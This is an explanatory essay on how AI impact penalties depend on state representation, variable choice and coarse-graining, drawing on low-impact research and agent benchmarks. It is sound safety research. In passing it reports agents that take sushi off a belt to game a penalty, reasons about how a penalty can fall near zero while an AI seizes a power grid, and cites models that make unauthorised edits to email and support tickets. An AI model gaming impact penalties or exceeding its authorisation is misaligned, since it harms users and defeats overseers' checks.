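# How impact measures depend on state representation and world-model ontology

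## What an impact measure is and where the description of the world enters

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action changes the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise. AI safety researchers proposed such rules to restrain artificial agents. Subtracting the number from an agent's reward gives the agent a reason to prefer plans that leave most things alone. But the number depends on the description of the world used to compute it, sometimes so heavily that the same action can score zero, a little, or more than any reward could outweigh.

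The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. A designer who anticipates this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls. Nobody can list every such harm in advance, so a general penalty on change looks attractive.

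Suppose the measure counts the variables that end up different after the robot knocks over the vase. If the description contains only the position of the box, the count is zero. If it contains the variable "the vase is whole", the count is one. If it tracks forty pieces of pottery separately, the count may be forty. A description that tracks every air molecule in an ordinary room has about 10<sup>27</sup> positions, and the collision changes nearly all of them, as would walking carefully round the vase. Each count is arithmetically correct, and the physics of the room gives no reason to prefer one. Amodei and colleagues noticed the same thing about a spinning fan, which can count as a constant or a constantly changing environment depending on the representation and the distance measure used.

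### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's utility function, the quantity it acts to maximise, as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. They proposed the penalty because a goal like "make paperclips" is harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a very powerful one, and the list of exceptions needed to make it safe (such as "and don't kill anyone") grows with the system's power. A working R would make many carelessly written goals tolerable. They wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

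*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides an impact penalty into a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. The deviation measure turns the gap between the actual outcome and the baseline into a number. The scale is Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. If s is the actual state and b is the baseline state, the penalty R is d(s, b), where d is the deviation measure.

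An impact measure needs a baseline because the world changes on its own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, some of the penalised agents took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have counted as a change. Most proposals therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein define doing nothing as the AI never starting up, while Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

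The penalty scale μ must be small enough that the robot still makes the changes its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot can cross a room without breaking vases but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. In the following example, with invented numbers, the robot makes the intended choice in both cases. Let delivering the box be worth 10 by the short path and 9 by the detour, and let μ be 3. If the variables include "the vase is whole", the short path, which breaks the vase, yields 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot takes the detour. An omelette worth 50 that requires breaking three eggs yields 50 − 9 = 41, so the robot makes it.

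Changing only the description changes what the robot does. Without the vase variable, the short path wins by 10 to 9 and the vase breaks. If each eggshell becomes ten separately tracked pieces, the omelette yields 50 − 90 = −40 and the robot does not cook. If the description includes air molecules, both routes across the room carry a very large penalty, and any difference between the penalties depends on air currents and hardly at all on the vase. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the limiting case: once every available action scores the maximum, the penalty cancels out of the comparison and the agent behaves as though it had none. A designer can get the robot to make the omelette by lowering μ, and Lindner and colleagues note that the scale often has to convert the units of the penalty into those of the reward. But adjusting μ cannot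 make the penalty count a vase that the description omits.

### From microstate to feature

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the "state" is what the formal model of the environment supplies at each time step. Theorists usually take the set of states as given, but in a real room something has to produce those states. Following the vase through four levels of description helps show how this happens.

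The lowest level is the microstate, a complete physical description of the world at one moment, down to every particle. The room with the vase on its table is in a different microstate a millisecond later because the air has moved.

An observation is what reaches the agent's sensors, such as a camera image. A vast number of microstates produce the same image, so an observation usefully omits the individual air molecules, but it also omits a hairline crack on the far side of the vase. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggested that limited perception might filter out irrelevant detail in this way, but noted that poisonous gas in a room can be as hard to perceive as ordinary air.

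A macrostate, or cell, is a set of observations (or of the microstates behind them) that the description treats as the same. For example, images of a vase in morning light and in afternoon light differ, but a description that ignores lighting puts them in one macrostate. Grouping possibilities this way is called coarse-graining. Whoever chooses the grouping decides whether a green vase and a red vase share a macrostate.

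A feature is one variable in a description of the macrostate. For example, three features might describe a vase: whether it is whole or broken, green or red, and on the table or on the floor. Together they distinguish eight macrostates. When the robot hits the green vase, the description goes from (whole, green, table) to (broken, green, floor), so two of the three features change.

Each level is a function of the one before it, so information can be lost from one level to the next but not recovered. If the camera does not register the gas, no later choice of features can supply the missing information, and a penalty that compares macrostates will be zero for releasing the gas until there is a visible effect, such as a person collapsing. A robot that remembers earlier images can do better than one that uses a single frame, but it still cannot recover information missing from its whole history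 of images.

So far the chain describes one moment. To score an action before taking it, the agent also has to predict what will follow, using a world model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define this as a predictive model of how the agent and its environment evolve under actions. In its general form, it gives a probability for each sequence of future states, given the present state and a planned sequence of actions. They deliberately leave open what a "state" is. It may be a camera image, a list of numbers inside a trained network, a set of physical quantities, or a set of symbols for objects and their relations. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar definition, but says the model predicts the "task-relevant aspects" of the environment. That is sensible for engineering but awkward for impact measures, because a side effect is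 by definition something the task did not require. For a robot whose task involves only the box, the vase is not task-relevant until it gets in the way.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a world model contains. A symbolic model of the room may contain vases, tables and the relation "on". A model that predicts video frames outputs pixels, so someone who wants to penalise broken vases must first work out which patterns of pixels represent vases. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably, but keeping them separate is useful because two models can contain the same kinds of objects and still predict different futures. De Blanc was concerned that a goal stated in terms of one ontology may have no clear meaning after the agent adopts another. A penalty stated in those terms has the same weakness.

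### Where the description enters

The description of the world enters most visibly through the list of variables. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction gives off a tonne of poison and another gives off five tonnes of oxygen. The poisonous reaction gets the smaller penalty. Mass is an objective quantity, and the plant may measure it without error, but the list has no entry for toxicity.

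The partition into macrostates is a separate choice from the list of variables, even though every list of variables determines a partition. Describing a vase with the single variable "whole" divides the world's possible states into two macrostates. Suppose we add "holds water" and "stands upright", and that in this room the three variables are always all true or all false. There are still two macrostates, but breaking the vase now changes three variables instead of one. Adding these variables would not affect a measure that depends only on which macrostate the world is in, but splitting a macrostate in two would.

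The description of the world also enters through the weights a measure gives to different changes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years as a result. If changes are weighted by the mass they displace, killing every human being is trivial next to that shift. Equal weights also depend on the description. Some deviation measures average over states the agent can reach or goals it could achieve, and in an equal average over states, the share that falls to intact vases depends on how many kinds of intact vase the description distinguishes. That share is a half if there is one state for "whole" and one for "broken", but two thirds if "whole" is split into separate states for green and red vases. Krakovna and colleagues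 suggest that weights could instead come from human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than others.

The world model enters because R is usually computed from predicted outcomes. Naiff and Goel list a prediction model among the requirements for assessing impact, along with the default world and the measure itself. If two robots have the same features, including whether the electrical socket works, but only one has a model in which spilled water spreads across the floor and shorts the socket, they will score the same collision differently. More accurate prediction does not remove the difficulty. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent with very good foresight will predict large consequences from almost every action and may end up doing nothing. They add that an advanced system might revise its own features to predict better, and the designer would then no longer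 control how detailed the description is.

The line between agent and environment is easier to overlook. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI's own electricity consumption cannot be one of the variables, because it differs between a world where the AI is running and one where it isn't, no matter what the AI does. The whole county's consumption could be one, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

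One experiment by Krakovna and colleagues depends on the same distinction. In a small grid, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner, while pushing it to the right is recoverable because the agent can push it back. Yet a penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state gave both moves the maximum score of 1, because after pushing the box back the agent is standing on the wrong side of it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the deviation measure, which also gives the same score for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, and they are right that it is too crude. But the result also depends on the agent's own square being part of the state. If the state included only the box, and the time it takes to push it back were ignored, the same measure would give 0 for the push to the right and 1 for the push into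 the corner.

### Dependence and defect

For each impact measure, one can calculate whether the score changes with the description of the world. Whether such a change is a defect depends on the measure's purpose. Impact measures were attractive partly because designers would not have to spell out human values. Anyone who still hopes to avoid doing so has reason to see the change as a defect, because choosing the variables requires judgments about those values. Arbital's entry makes this point, calling the question of which variables matter value-laden.

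In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Victoria Krakovna, first author on the sushi experiments, said that it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and value-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about what humans care about. Krakovna did not think it very important to try. Preferences can enter through the representation or through the weights. Krakovna suggested using the coarsest description that still captures every distinction the human reward function makes. By that standard, a rise in the impact score makes the measure better if it comes from adding poisonous gas to the description and worse if it comes from adding air molecules, although the two changes are formally of the same kind.

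One contributor to the LessWrong discussion suspected that an impact measure needs a representation very close to the one people use to value different worlds, and that designers who had it could simply teach the agent human values and drop the impact measure. Another thought the only relevant test was whether designing an impact measure is easier than learning human values in general, and that some methods plausibly pass it already.

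## Distances between states and the choice of variables

The most direct way to build an impact measure is to write down a list of features and calculate how far their values have moved from the baseline. Naiff and Goel give the general form. Each feature is a function φ<sub>i</sub> that takes a state and returns a number, and N of them together turn a state s into a list of numbers:

Φ(s) = (φ<sub>1</sub>(s), …, φ<sub>N</sub>(s))

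The impact is the gap D between the list for the actual state s and the list for the baseline state b. One choice they give for D is the expected size of the largest single difference:

D = E[ max<sub>i</sub> |φ<sub>i</sub>(s) − φ<sub>i</sub>(b)| ]

The E is an average over whatever is uncertain, including what the baseline world would have been like. Naiff and Goel use the formula to express a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, who imagined billions of features such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness at the poles and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features have to be coarse enough that a harmless agent leaves them alone, and numerous enough that a dangerous agent could hardly avoid disturbing some.

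### Units, weights and duplicates

Air pressure and share prices have no common unit. Suppose one plan would change only the air pressure in Dhaka, by 100 pascals, and another would change only the share index, by 20 points. If impact is the largest difference in any feature, the first plan scores 100 and the second 20. Weather forecasters usually give pressure in hectopascals, which are a hundred times larger. In those units the first plan scores 1, which reverses the ranking. The penalty scale μ cannot fix this, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. The designer needs a separate weight for every feature, and there may be billions of them.

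A common remedy in statistics is to divide each feature by its usual variation. If the pressure normally varies by 400 pascals and the index by 40 points, the two plans score 0.25 and 0.5 whatever the units. But the weights then depend on past variation, which may have little to do with importance. Breaking a vase would score low in a house where vases break every week, and the score would be undefined in a house where none had ever broken, because the usual variation would be zero.

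Duplicate features also affect the score, by an amount that depends on the distance D. Suppose every feature is yes-or-no, coded as 0 or 1, and three of them always change together when a vase breaks. The sum of the differences is then 3, the Euclidean distance is √3 (about 1.7), and the largest difference is 1. Using the largest difference therefore removes the effect of duplicates, but it also gives breaking the vase the same score as breaking the vase and burning down the house.

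Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool in statistics, adjusts for how strongly the features vary together, so two features that nearly always change together count as roughly one. It also stays the same if someone rescales the features or replaces them with sums and differences of one another, provided the estimates of their variation are converted as well. The choice of units and most duplicate features therefore no longer affect the score, but other ways of rewriting the feature list still do.

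### A recoding that reverses the order

Suppose a room has an intact vase, an open door and a lamp that is on, and that it would stay that way if the robot did nothing. Act A breaks the vase. Act B breaks the vase, shuts the door and turns off the lamp. If the state has one feature for each object, A changes one and B changes three.

Another description keeps "the vase is intact" but replaces the other two features with "the vase is intact if and only if the door is open" and "the vase is intact if and only if the lamp is on". An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false. After act B the vase is broken and the door is shut, so the statement about the door is true, as it was at the start.

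| Feature | Baseline | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | yes | no | no |
| Door open | yes | yes | no |
| Lamp on | yes | yes | no |
| Vase intact if and only if door open | yes | no | yes |
| Vase intact if and only if lamp on | yes | no | yes |
| **Changes, listing vase, door and lamp** | – | 1 | 3 |
| **Changes, listing vase and the two "if and only if" features** | – | 3 | 1 |

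The second list contains the same information as the first, since both distinguish the same eight states. For example, someone who knows that the vase is broken and that the statement about the door is false can work out that the door is open. But if the two acts complete the robot's task equally well, a robot penalised under the second list will shut the door and turn off the lamp to have less impact.

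Adjusting the weights does not remove the reversal. In the first list, B changes every feature that A changes and two more, so B scores higher under any positive weights. In the second list, A scores higher for the same reason. Mahalanobis distance does not remove the reversal either if all eight states are equally likely, because the features in each list are then uncorrelated and equally variable, and the distance ranks the acts as counting does. Taking the largest difference avoids the reversal, since it gives both acts a score of 1 under both lists, but only because, with yes-or-no features, it measures whether any feature has changed.

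### Miller's argument and Goodman's "grue"

In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller used the same construction against a theory of scientific progress. Scientists often replace one false theory with another that seems closer to the truth, and some philosophers hoped to measure closeness by, roughly, counting mistakes. The entry on truthlikeness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Miller's objection with an example about the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" has three. Now call the weather Minnesotan when it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and Arizonan when it is hot if and only if it is windy. The true description becomes "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". The first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which has three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan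 and Arizonan", which has one.

The choice of vocabulary does not affect whether a forecast is true, but in this example it does affect how far the forecast is from the truth. Logic alone gives no reason to reject the new words as compounds of the old ones, because the old words can equally well be defined in terms of the new. For example, it is rainy exactly when "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false. The vase example has the same structure, with the baseline in place of the true weather and the outcomes of the two acts in place of the forecasts.

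In 1975 Miller extended the argument to numerical predictions, where switching between two ordinary sets of variables can reverse a ranking. For example, two rooms in a house might both be at 20 degrees. One plan warms both rooms by 4 degrees, and another warms one by 3 and cools the other by 3. Adding up the changes in the two room temperatures gives 8 for the first plan and 6 for the second. A heating engineer might instead record the average temperature and the difference between the rooms. Adding up the changes in those variables gives 4 for the first plan, all from the average, and 6 for the second, all from the difference.

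The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed an older puzzle about vocabulary in the 1950s, using the invented word "grue". In a common simplified version, a thing is grue if it is green before, say, 2030 or blue from 2030 on. Every green emerald seen so far has also been grue, so the observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours from 2030 on. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped, and "green" can then be defined from "grue" and "bleen" just as "grue" was defined from "green" and "blue".

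Grue causes fewer problems for impact measures than Miller's recoding does. If the baseline is the starting state, a green vase that nobody touches stops being grue in 2030, and the robot could avoid the penalty by painting it blue. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the actual vase and its counterfactual counterpart are compared on the same date, so painting the vase counts as a change whether it is described as green or grue. Miller's example combines features that hold at the same moment, so choosing a different baseline does not remove the problem.

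### Whether some variables are more natural

The usual reply is that "hot" and "rainy" are real properties and "Minnesotan" is an artificial one. Some philosophers say that the right words "carve reality at the joints". To use this reply in designing a robot, we need a test of naturalness that picks out vases and doors, and the candidate tests give rather different results.

One option is to take the variables from physics. The metaphysician David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the low-impact proposal) held that developed science should decide which properties are genuine, which makes the basic terms of our best fundamental theory the best guess. Those terms don't include "vase" or "door", so a robot that used them would be back to counting particles, though Armstrong's view may be good metaphysics.

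The encyclopedia entry mentions another possible sign of a genuine property, that it takes part in causal relations, and this works better in the example. The robot can break the vase, shut the door or switch off the lamp separately, and each act changes one feature in the first list. In the second list, shutting the door and switching off the lamp also change one feature each, but breaking the vase changes three. A rule favouring lists in which simple acts change few features would therefore select the first. This is probably the best justification for choosing the first list, but it depends on how the room is wired. If an alarm shut the door and turned off the lamp whenever the vase broke, breaking the vase would change three features in the first list and only one in the second. The rule would then select the second list, and the score would leave out the alarm's effects.

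A third test is whether people use the variable. Goodman's answer to the grue puzzle was that we are entitled to use "green" because people have long made successful predictions with it. Peter Gärdenfors, whose work the encyclopedia entry also describes, proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour, and supported this partly with evidence from language. These accounts suit an impact measure fairly well, since its purpose is to protect things that people notice. But the description then depends on facts about people's concepts, though not yet on their values. People also care about some features that have the same form as those in the second list, such as whether a bottle contains poison if and only if its label has a warning.

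Other philosophers, including Raclavský in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, reject Miller's premise that closeness should survive translation. Pavel Tichý had earlier denied that the two weather vocabularies describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one respect in the first vocabulary, but their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's closeness to others is part of what makes it that possibility, the translations are wrong and there is no contradiction. This may rescue a theory of truthlikeness, but it helps a robot's designer very little, because the camera image after act A is the same whichever list the robot uses, and somebody still has to choose the list.

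### When the variable is natural but wrong

In the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on mass favoured the tonne of poison over the five tonnes of oxygen. They point out that rescaling the penalty only offers a choice between a plant that does not run and one that may release poison. Yet mass would pass almost any test of naturalness, because it is basic to physics, it has causes and effects, and people have weighed things for thousands of years.

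Separate features for the two substances would help, provided that a tonne of poison had more than five times the weight of a tonne of oxygen. The masses can be calculated from chemistry, but the ratio of the weights has to be based on how the substances affect living things and how much we care about those effects. Even with suitable weights, a distance is never negative, so using it as a penalty cannot reward an improvement. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work. People would want the agent to do this, but the penalty would discourage it.

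*Distance Functions are Hard*, an Alignment Forum post by Grue_Slinky, considers several attempts to define how different two things are, including two computer programs, two images and two possible worlds. It cites low-impact agents as a case where people want a distance between worlds. Grue_Slinky looked through the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, which runs to more than 700 pages, and found that most of the applied entries were the obvious choice given existing mathematics, such as counting the edits that turn one string into another. In fields without such mathematics, the distances did little to clarify the underlying ideas. The post concludes that the distance a researcher wants is probably "inherently value-laden", which would make defining it as hard as specifying human values.

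Commenters objected that face-recognition systems learn useful distances from examples, and that the problem is writing distances by hand. Grue_Slinky partly agreed, and narrowed the claim to distances that someone has to specify in full. Learned distances can also fail, because a trained encoder may discard the feature that matters.

Naiff and Goel are more hopeful about writing down impact than writing down values. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, although not on whether it was good. The features used to measure impact can also be stand-ins for what people value. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, many things they do care about would change. Using stand-ins makes the task easier, but choosing them still requires value judgments, because a stand-in is useful only if it changes along with something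 that matters. Where people disagree even about impact, a cautious designer could use the highest score that anyone would give, but this works only if overestimating impact does little harm. In the vase example, taking the higher score from the two lists gives 3 for both acts, so the robot no longer has a reason to leave the door alone.

### Listing permitted changes

In 2018 Alex Turner proposed whitelisting, a method that avoids defining a distance between whole states. It permits a list of changes and penalises all others. The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a probability for each class an object might belong to, such as "vase" or "heap of shards". When its action shifts probability from one class to another, it receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless that change is on the list. Each listed change has a direction, so the list can permit shards to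 become a vase without permitting the reverse. The agent can learn the list from examples of acceptable changes.

Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds no larger than five by five squares. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects on its way to the goal. With a whitelist, the agent completed every level without breaking any objects, even with moderate noise in its object recognition.

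The advantage of a whitelist over a distance is that it forbids unforeseen effects by default, but only if they change an object's class. In the room with the vase, acts A and B would get the same score, because a shut door is still a door and a lamp that is off is still a lamp. Turner acknowledged from the start that passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, because an erased hard drive is still a hard drive. Dividing "hard drive" into "drive with data" and "blank drive" would fix that case, but someone would have to think of the distinction in advance.

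Turner later abandoned the idea that impact consists of changes in what objects are, and listed events it misses, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing an important exam and losing your sight. Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but matter to no one. Turner concluded that an event is a big deal to people when it changes their ability to get what they want. The cases are persuasive against class labels. A longer list of features could include the location of the keys, but it would still not explain why that matters more than the position of a cushion.

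### State comparison in software benchmarks

Developers of office software have already made much of the choice of variables. A calendar service stores its events in a table with fixed columns, and a program can compare the table before and after an agent works on it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine language models this way on 224 tasks, using copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, and tag the other if it mentions Argentina.

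The test program records every table at the start and the end, then lists the rows that the agent added, the rows it deleted, and those that kept their identifier but changed their contents. Every difference must match something the task called for or fall within a field that the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference reduces the task's score to zero. Each copy runs in isolation, so the starting state can serve as the baseline without the trouble that the sushi belt caused.

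Miller's recoding does not affect this test. The rule divides end states into permitted and forbidden ones, and relabelling the columns does not move a state from one group to the other, as long as the permissions are translated too. The test has the same drawback as taking the largest difference. Deleting one unrelated file and deleting a thousand both score zero.

The comparison also depends on what the designers put in the tables. Pysklo and colleagues left out notifications, analytics and caching, reasoning that the agent cannot see them and the evaluation does not need them. That is reasonable for checking whether an agent completed a task, but it leaves gaps in a measure of impact. If an agent posts an insulting message and then deletes it, the message table ends up as it started, although colleagues may have read the notification. Copying a confidential file outside the four services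 would also leave the tables unchanged. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, examines the agent's actions as well as the resulting project files, which helps detect changes that the agent later undoes. But it uses simulated network services, which, according to its limitations section, restrict its measurement of effects further along the network.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures collateral damage from the record of actions. It defines collateral damage as any successful change to an email, calendar or support ticket that the user did not authorise, apart from bookkeeping such as marking a message as read after answering it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket. At least one unauthorised change occurred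 in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

Those figures depend on what counts as a change. The rate fell to 13.3% when the researchers excused extra operations on items the agent already had permission to alter, and to 7.6% when they counted only changes visible outside the organisation. The agents' actions were the same in each case. The ranking of the models was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the original rule and the first alternative and 0.83 between the original and the second (1 would mean an identical order).

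People also disagreed at times about whether the user had authorised a change. Three annotators judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's labels and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. The benchmark also labels changes that outsiders could see, which separates a stray internal comment from an email to the wrong customer, but it does not estimate how much harm either one did.

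## Coarse-graining: deciding which differences count

If an impact measure compared complete physical descriptions of the world, its designer wouldn't have to choose variables, but nearly every act would look equally large. Arbital's entry points out that when someone twitches a thumb, the moving atoms eventually exert a minute force on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. A rule to affect as few particles as possible therefore favours no act over any other. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early version of the proposal he later wrote with Levinstein, Stuart Armstrong (2012) gives the example that if a plant in a back garden had belonged to another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes.

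Small artificial worlds have the same problem. A commenter on the 2012 post proposed giving an AI control of a five-by-five patch in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off by fixed rules. The impact would be the number of squares that end up different from a run without the AI. That world is fully visible and deterministic, but a small change can spread across the grid, and one person replied that the count might be too chaotic to be very useful.

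Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. In their set-up, the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates the probability of each possible world under X and under ¬X. This also fails if the worlds are described completely, because every world either contains the running AI or doesn't. Each world therefore has probability zero under X or under ¬X, and the two distributions are as different as possible, even if the AI does nothing after it starts.

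### Twenty billion questions

Their remedy is to sort the possible worlds into cells and compare the probabilities of the cells. They call it "twenty billion questions", because the answers to a huge number of questions about the world determine its cell. Each question asks for the value of one feature, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. For any world w, the world vector V<sub>w</sub> is the list of answers in that world. Two worlds v and w count as equivalent when V<sub>v</sub> = V<sub>w</sub>, and each class of equivalent worlds forms one cell. A continuous quantity such as air pressure has to be divided into ranges first, since otherwise hardly any two worlds would match. The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any cell:

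R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

If one cell has probability 0.30 with the AI running and 0.25 without it, and no other cell differs by more, R is 0.05.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of questions. Thirty yes-or-no questions give about a billion cells, and Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions or billions of questions. They expected harmful plans to become rapidly harder to find as the list grew, because a plan would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. They meant the list to stop an AI before it gained control of the world. They did not expect it to restrain an AI that already had control, since that AI could set every variable to any value.

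The questions don't have to capture concepts exactly. "The closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange" could mean the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but the signal would still help to sort worlds into cells. This makes the questions much easier to write than a definition of human welfare, but not easy to choose. The list in *The mathematics of reduced impact* includes circus ticket prices and the volume of sewage pumped through every city. The paper warns that the cells might group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider virtually identical.

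### A vase, some dust and four microstates

A small example shows both mistakes. Suppose a room has four microstates, because its vase is intact or broken and the dust on its floor lies in pattern a or b. Without the robot, the vase stays intact and the dust in pattern a. The harmless act of walking past the vase leaves it intact but moves the dust into pattern b. A harmful act breaks the vase and moves the dust into pattern b.

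Total variation distance is a standard way to compare two probability distributions P and Q. It adds up the differences in probability over all the cells c and halves the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> |P(c) − Q(c)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no cell is possible under both. It also equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event made up of cells. On the full description, the baseline puts probability 1 on "intact, a" and the harmless act puts probability 1 on "intact, b". The probability of each of these cells therefore differs by 1, and half the sum of the differences is 1. The other entries are calculated the same way.

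| Description | Harmless act | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| All four microstates | 1 | 1 |
| Two cells, by vase | 0 | 1 |
| Two cells, by dust | 1 | 1 |
| One cell for everything | 0 | 0 |

Only the division by vase separates the two acts. The division by dust has just as few cells but does no better than the full description, so coarseness alone does not make a description useful. Here the vase division is also the coarsest one that keeps every distinction people care about, which is the standard Krakovna suggested.

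Merging cells can never raise the total variation distance. Suppose two cells have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> under one distribution and q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> under the other. The merged cell contributes |(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>) − (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>)| to the sum. By the triangle inequality, this is at most |p<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>1</sub>| + |p<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>|, the two cells' contribution before the merger. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.3 and 0.4 under the second, the cells contribute 0.4 separately and nothing once merged, because both totals are 0.7. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a general result that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

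The inequality guarantees that a plan scoring 0.01 on a fine description scores at most 0.01 on every coarser one. It also means that the plan changes the probability of any event the fine description can express by at most one percentage point. A low score on a coarse description does not guarantee a low score on a finer one.

The inequality also does not guarantee that two acts keep the same order when the division changes. Suppose the robot could also break the vase so carefully that the dust stayed in pattern a. This act scores 1 and walking past scores 0 on the division by vase, and the scores are reversed on the division by dust. These scores are consistent with the inequality because neither division refines the other.

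### How more questions can weaken the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes the largest difference in any single cell, which behaves quite differently from total variation. They do not work through the consequence, but it follows directly from the formula. Suppose the only question is whether the AI has seized control of the power grid. The answer is certainly yes if the AI is running and certainly no if it isn't, so R and the total variation distance are both 1.

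Adding twenty yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and have nothing to do with the AI splits each of the two cells into 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. With the AI running, the probability is spread evenly over the million cells in which it has seized the grid. Without the AI, it is spread evenly over the other million. The difference in any one cell is about 0.000001, so the penalty R falls from 1 to about 0.000001, even though the AI still seizes the grid. Each further question of this kind halves R again. Total variation stays at 1 because it adds up all two million differences and halves the sum.

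Raising the penalty scale μ a millionfold would restore the penalty only for an AI with the same uncertainty. If the AI learned to predict all twenty answers, each distribution would fall into a single cell and R would return to 1, but the larger μ would make the penalty a million times its original size.

The maximum was meant to make the measure stricter. In the comments on the 2012 post, Armstrong argued that one suspicious reading should be enough, however normal the others were. If camera 5 is broken and every other security camera reports no intruder, the normal reports shouldn't offset the broken camera. But a cell in the formula is a combined answer to every question, so it doesn't correspond to one camera, and its probability shrinks as the number of cameras grows.

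Armstrong's advice about choosing variables is sensible, but it makes the problem worse because it favors unpredictable variables, which spread probability over many cells. Armstrong wanted variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances and more predictably to large ones. If the level of the Dow Jones share index were on the list, the AI might foresee that news of its own successful test would move the index, and would then do nothing. Armstrong wondered whether the index's volatility would be a better choice.

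The proposal can be changed to avoid this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and the 2012 post had suggested adding up the differences over all the cells, which gives twice the total variation distance. Another repair is to compare the answers to each question separately and take the largest difference. The power-grid question then gives 1 however many coin tosses are on the list. This version can miss changes in how the answers are correlated. If two switches are normally each on half the time, independently of each other, and the AI makes them always match while each stays on half the time, the separate comparisons give 0, although the total variation distance for the pair is 0.5.

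Naiff and Goel's version of the proposal also takes a maximum over features, so it doesn't vanish in this way, but it can give every act nearly the highest possible score. Their formula finds the largest feature difference between the actual state and each possible baseline state, then averages over the baselines. Suppose all features are coded as 0 or 1, and twenty of them are fair coin tosses whose baseline results are independent of the actual ones. The two states then agree on all twenty only about once in a million times, so even a harmless act scores almost exactly 1.

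*The mathematics of reduced impact* warned against comparing individual outcomes first and then averaging the differences. Someone might suspect that switching on the AI will cause a hurricane to strike a different place, without knowing where. If they imagine the two outcomes and compare them, they will expect a large difference. But the probability of a hurricane in each place is the same either way, so subtracting the probabilities gives zero. The post therefore estimates the probabilities with and without the AI before subtracting.

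### Measures without a list of questions

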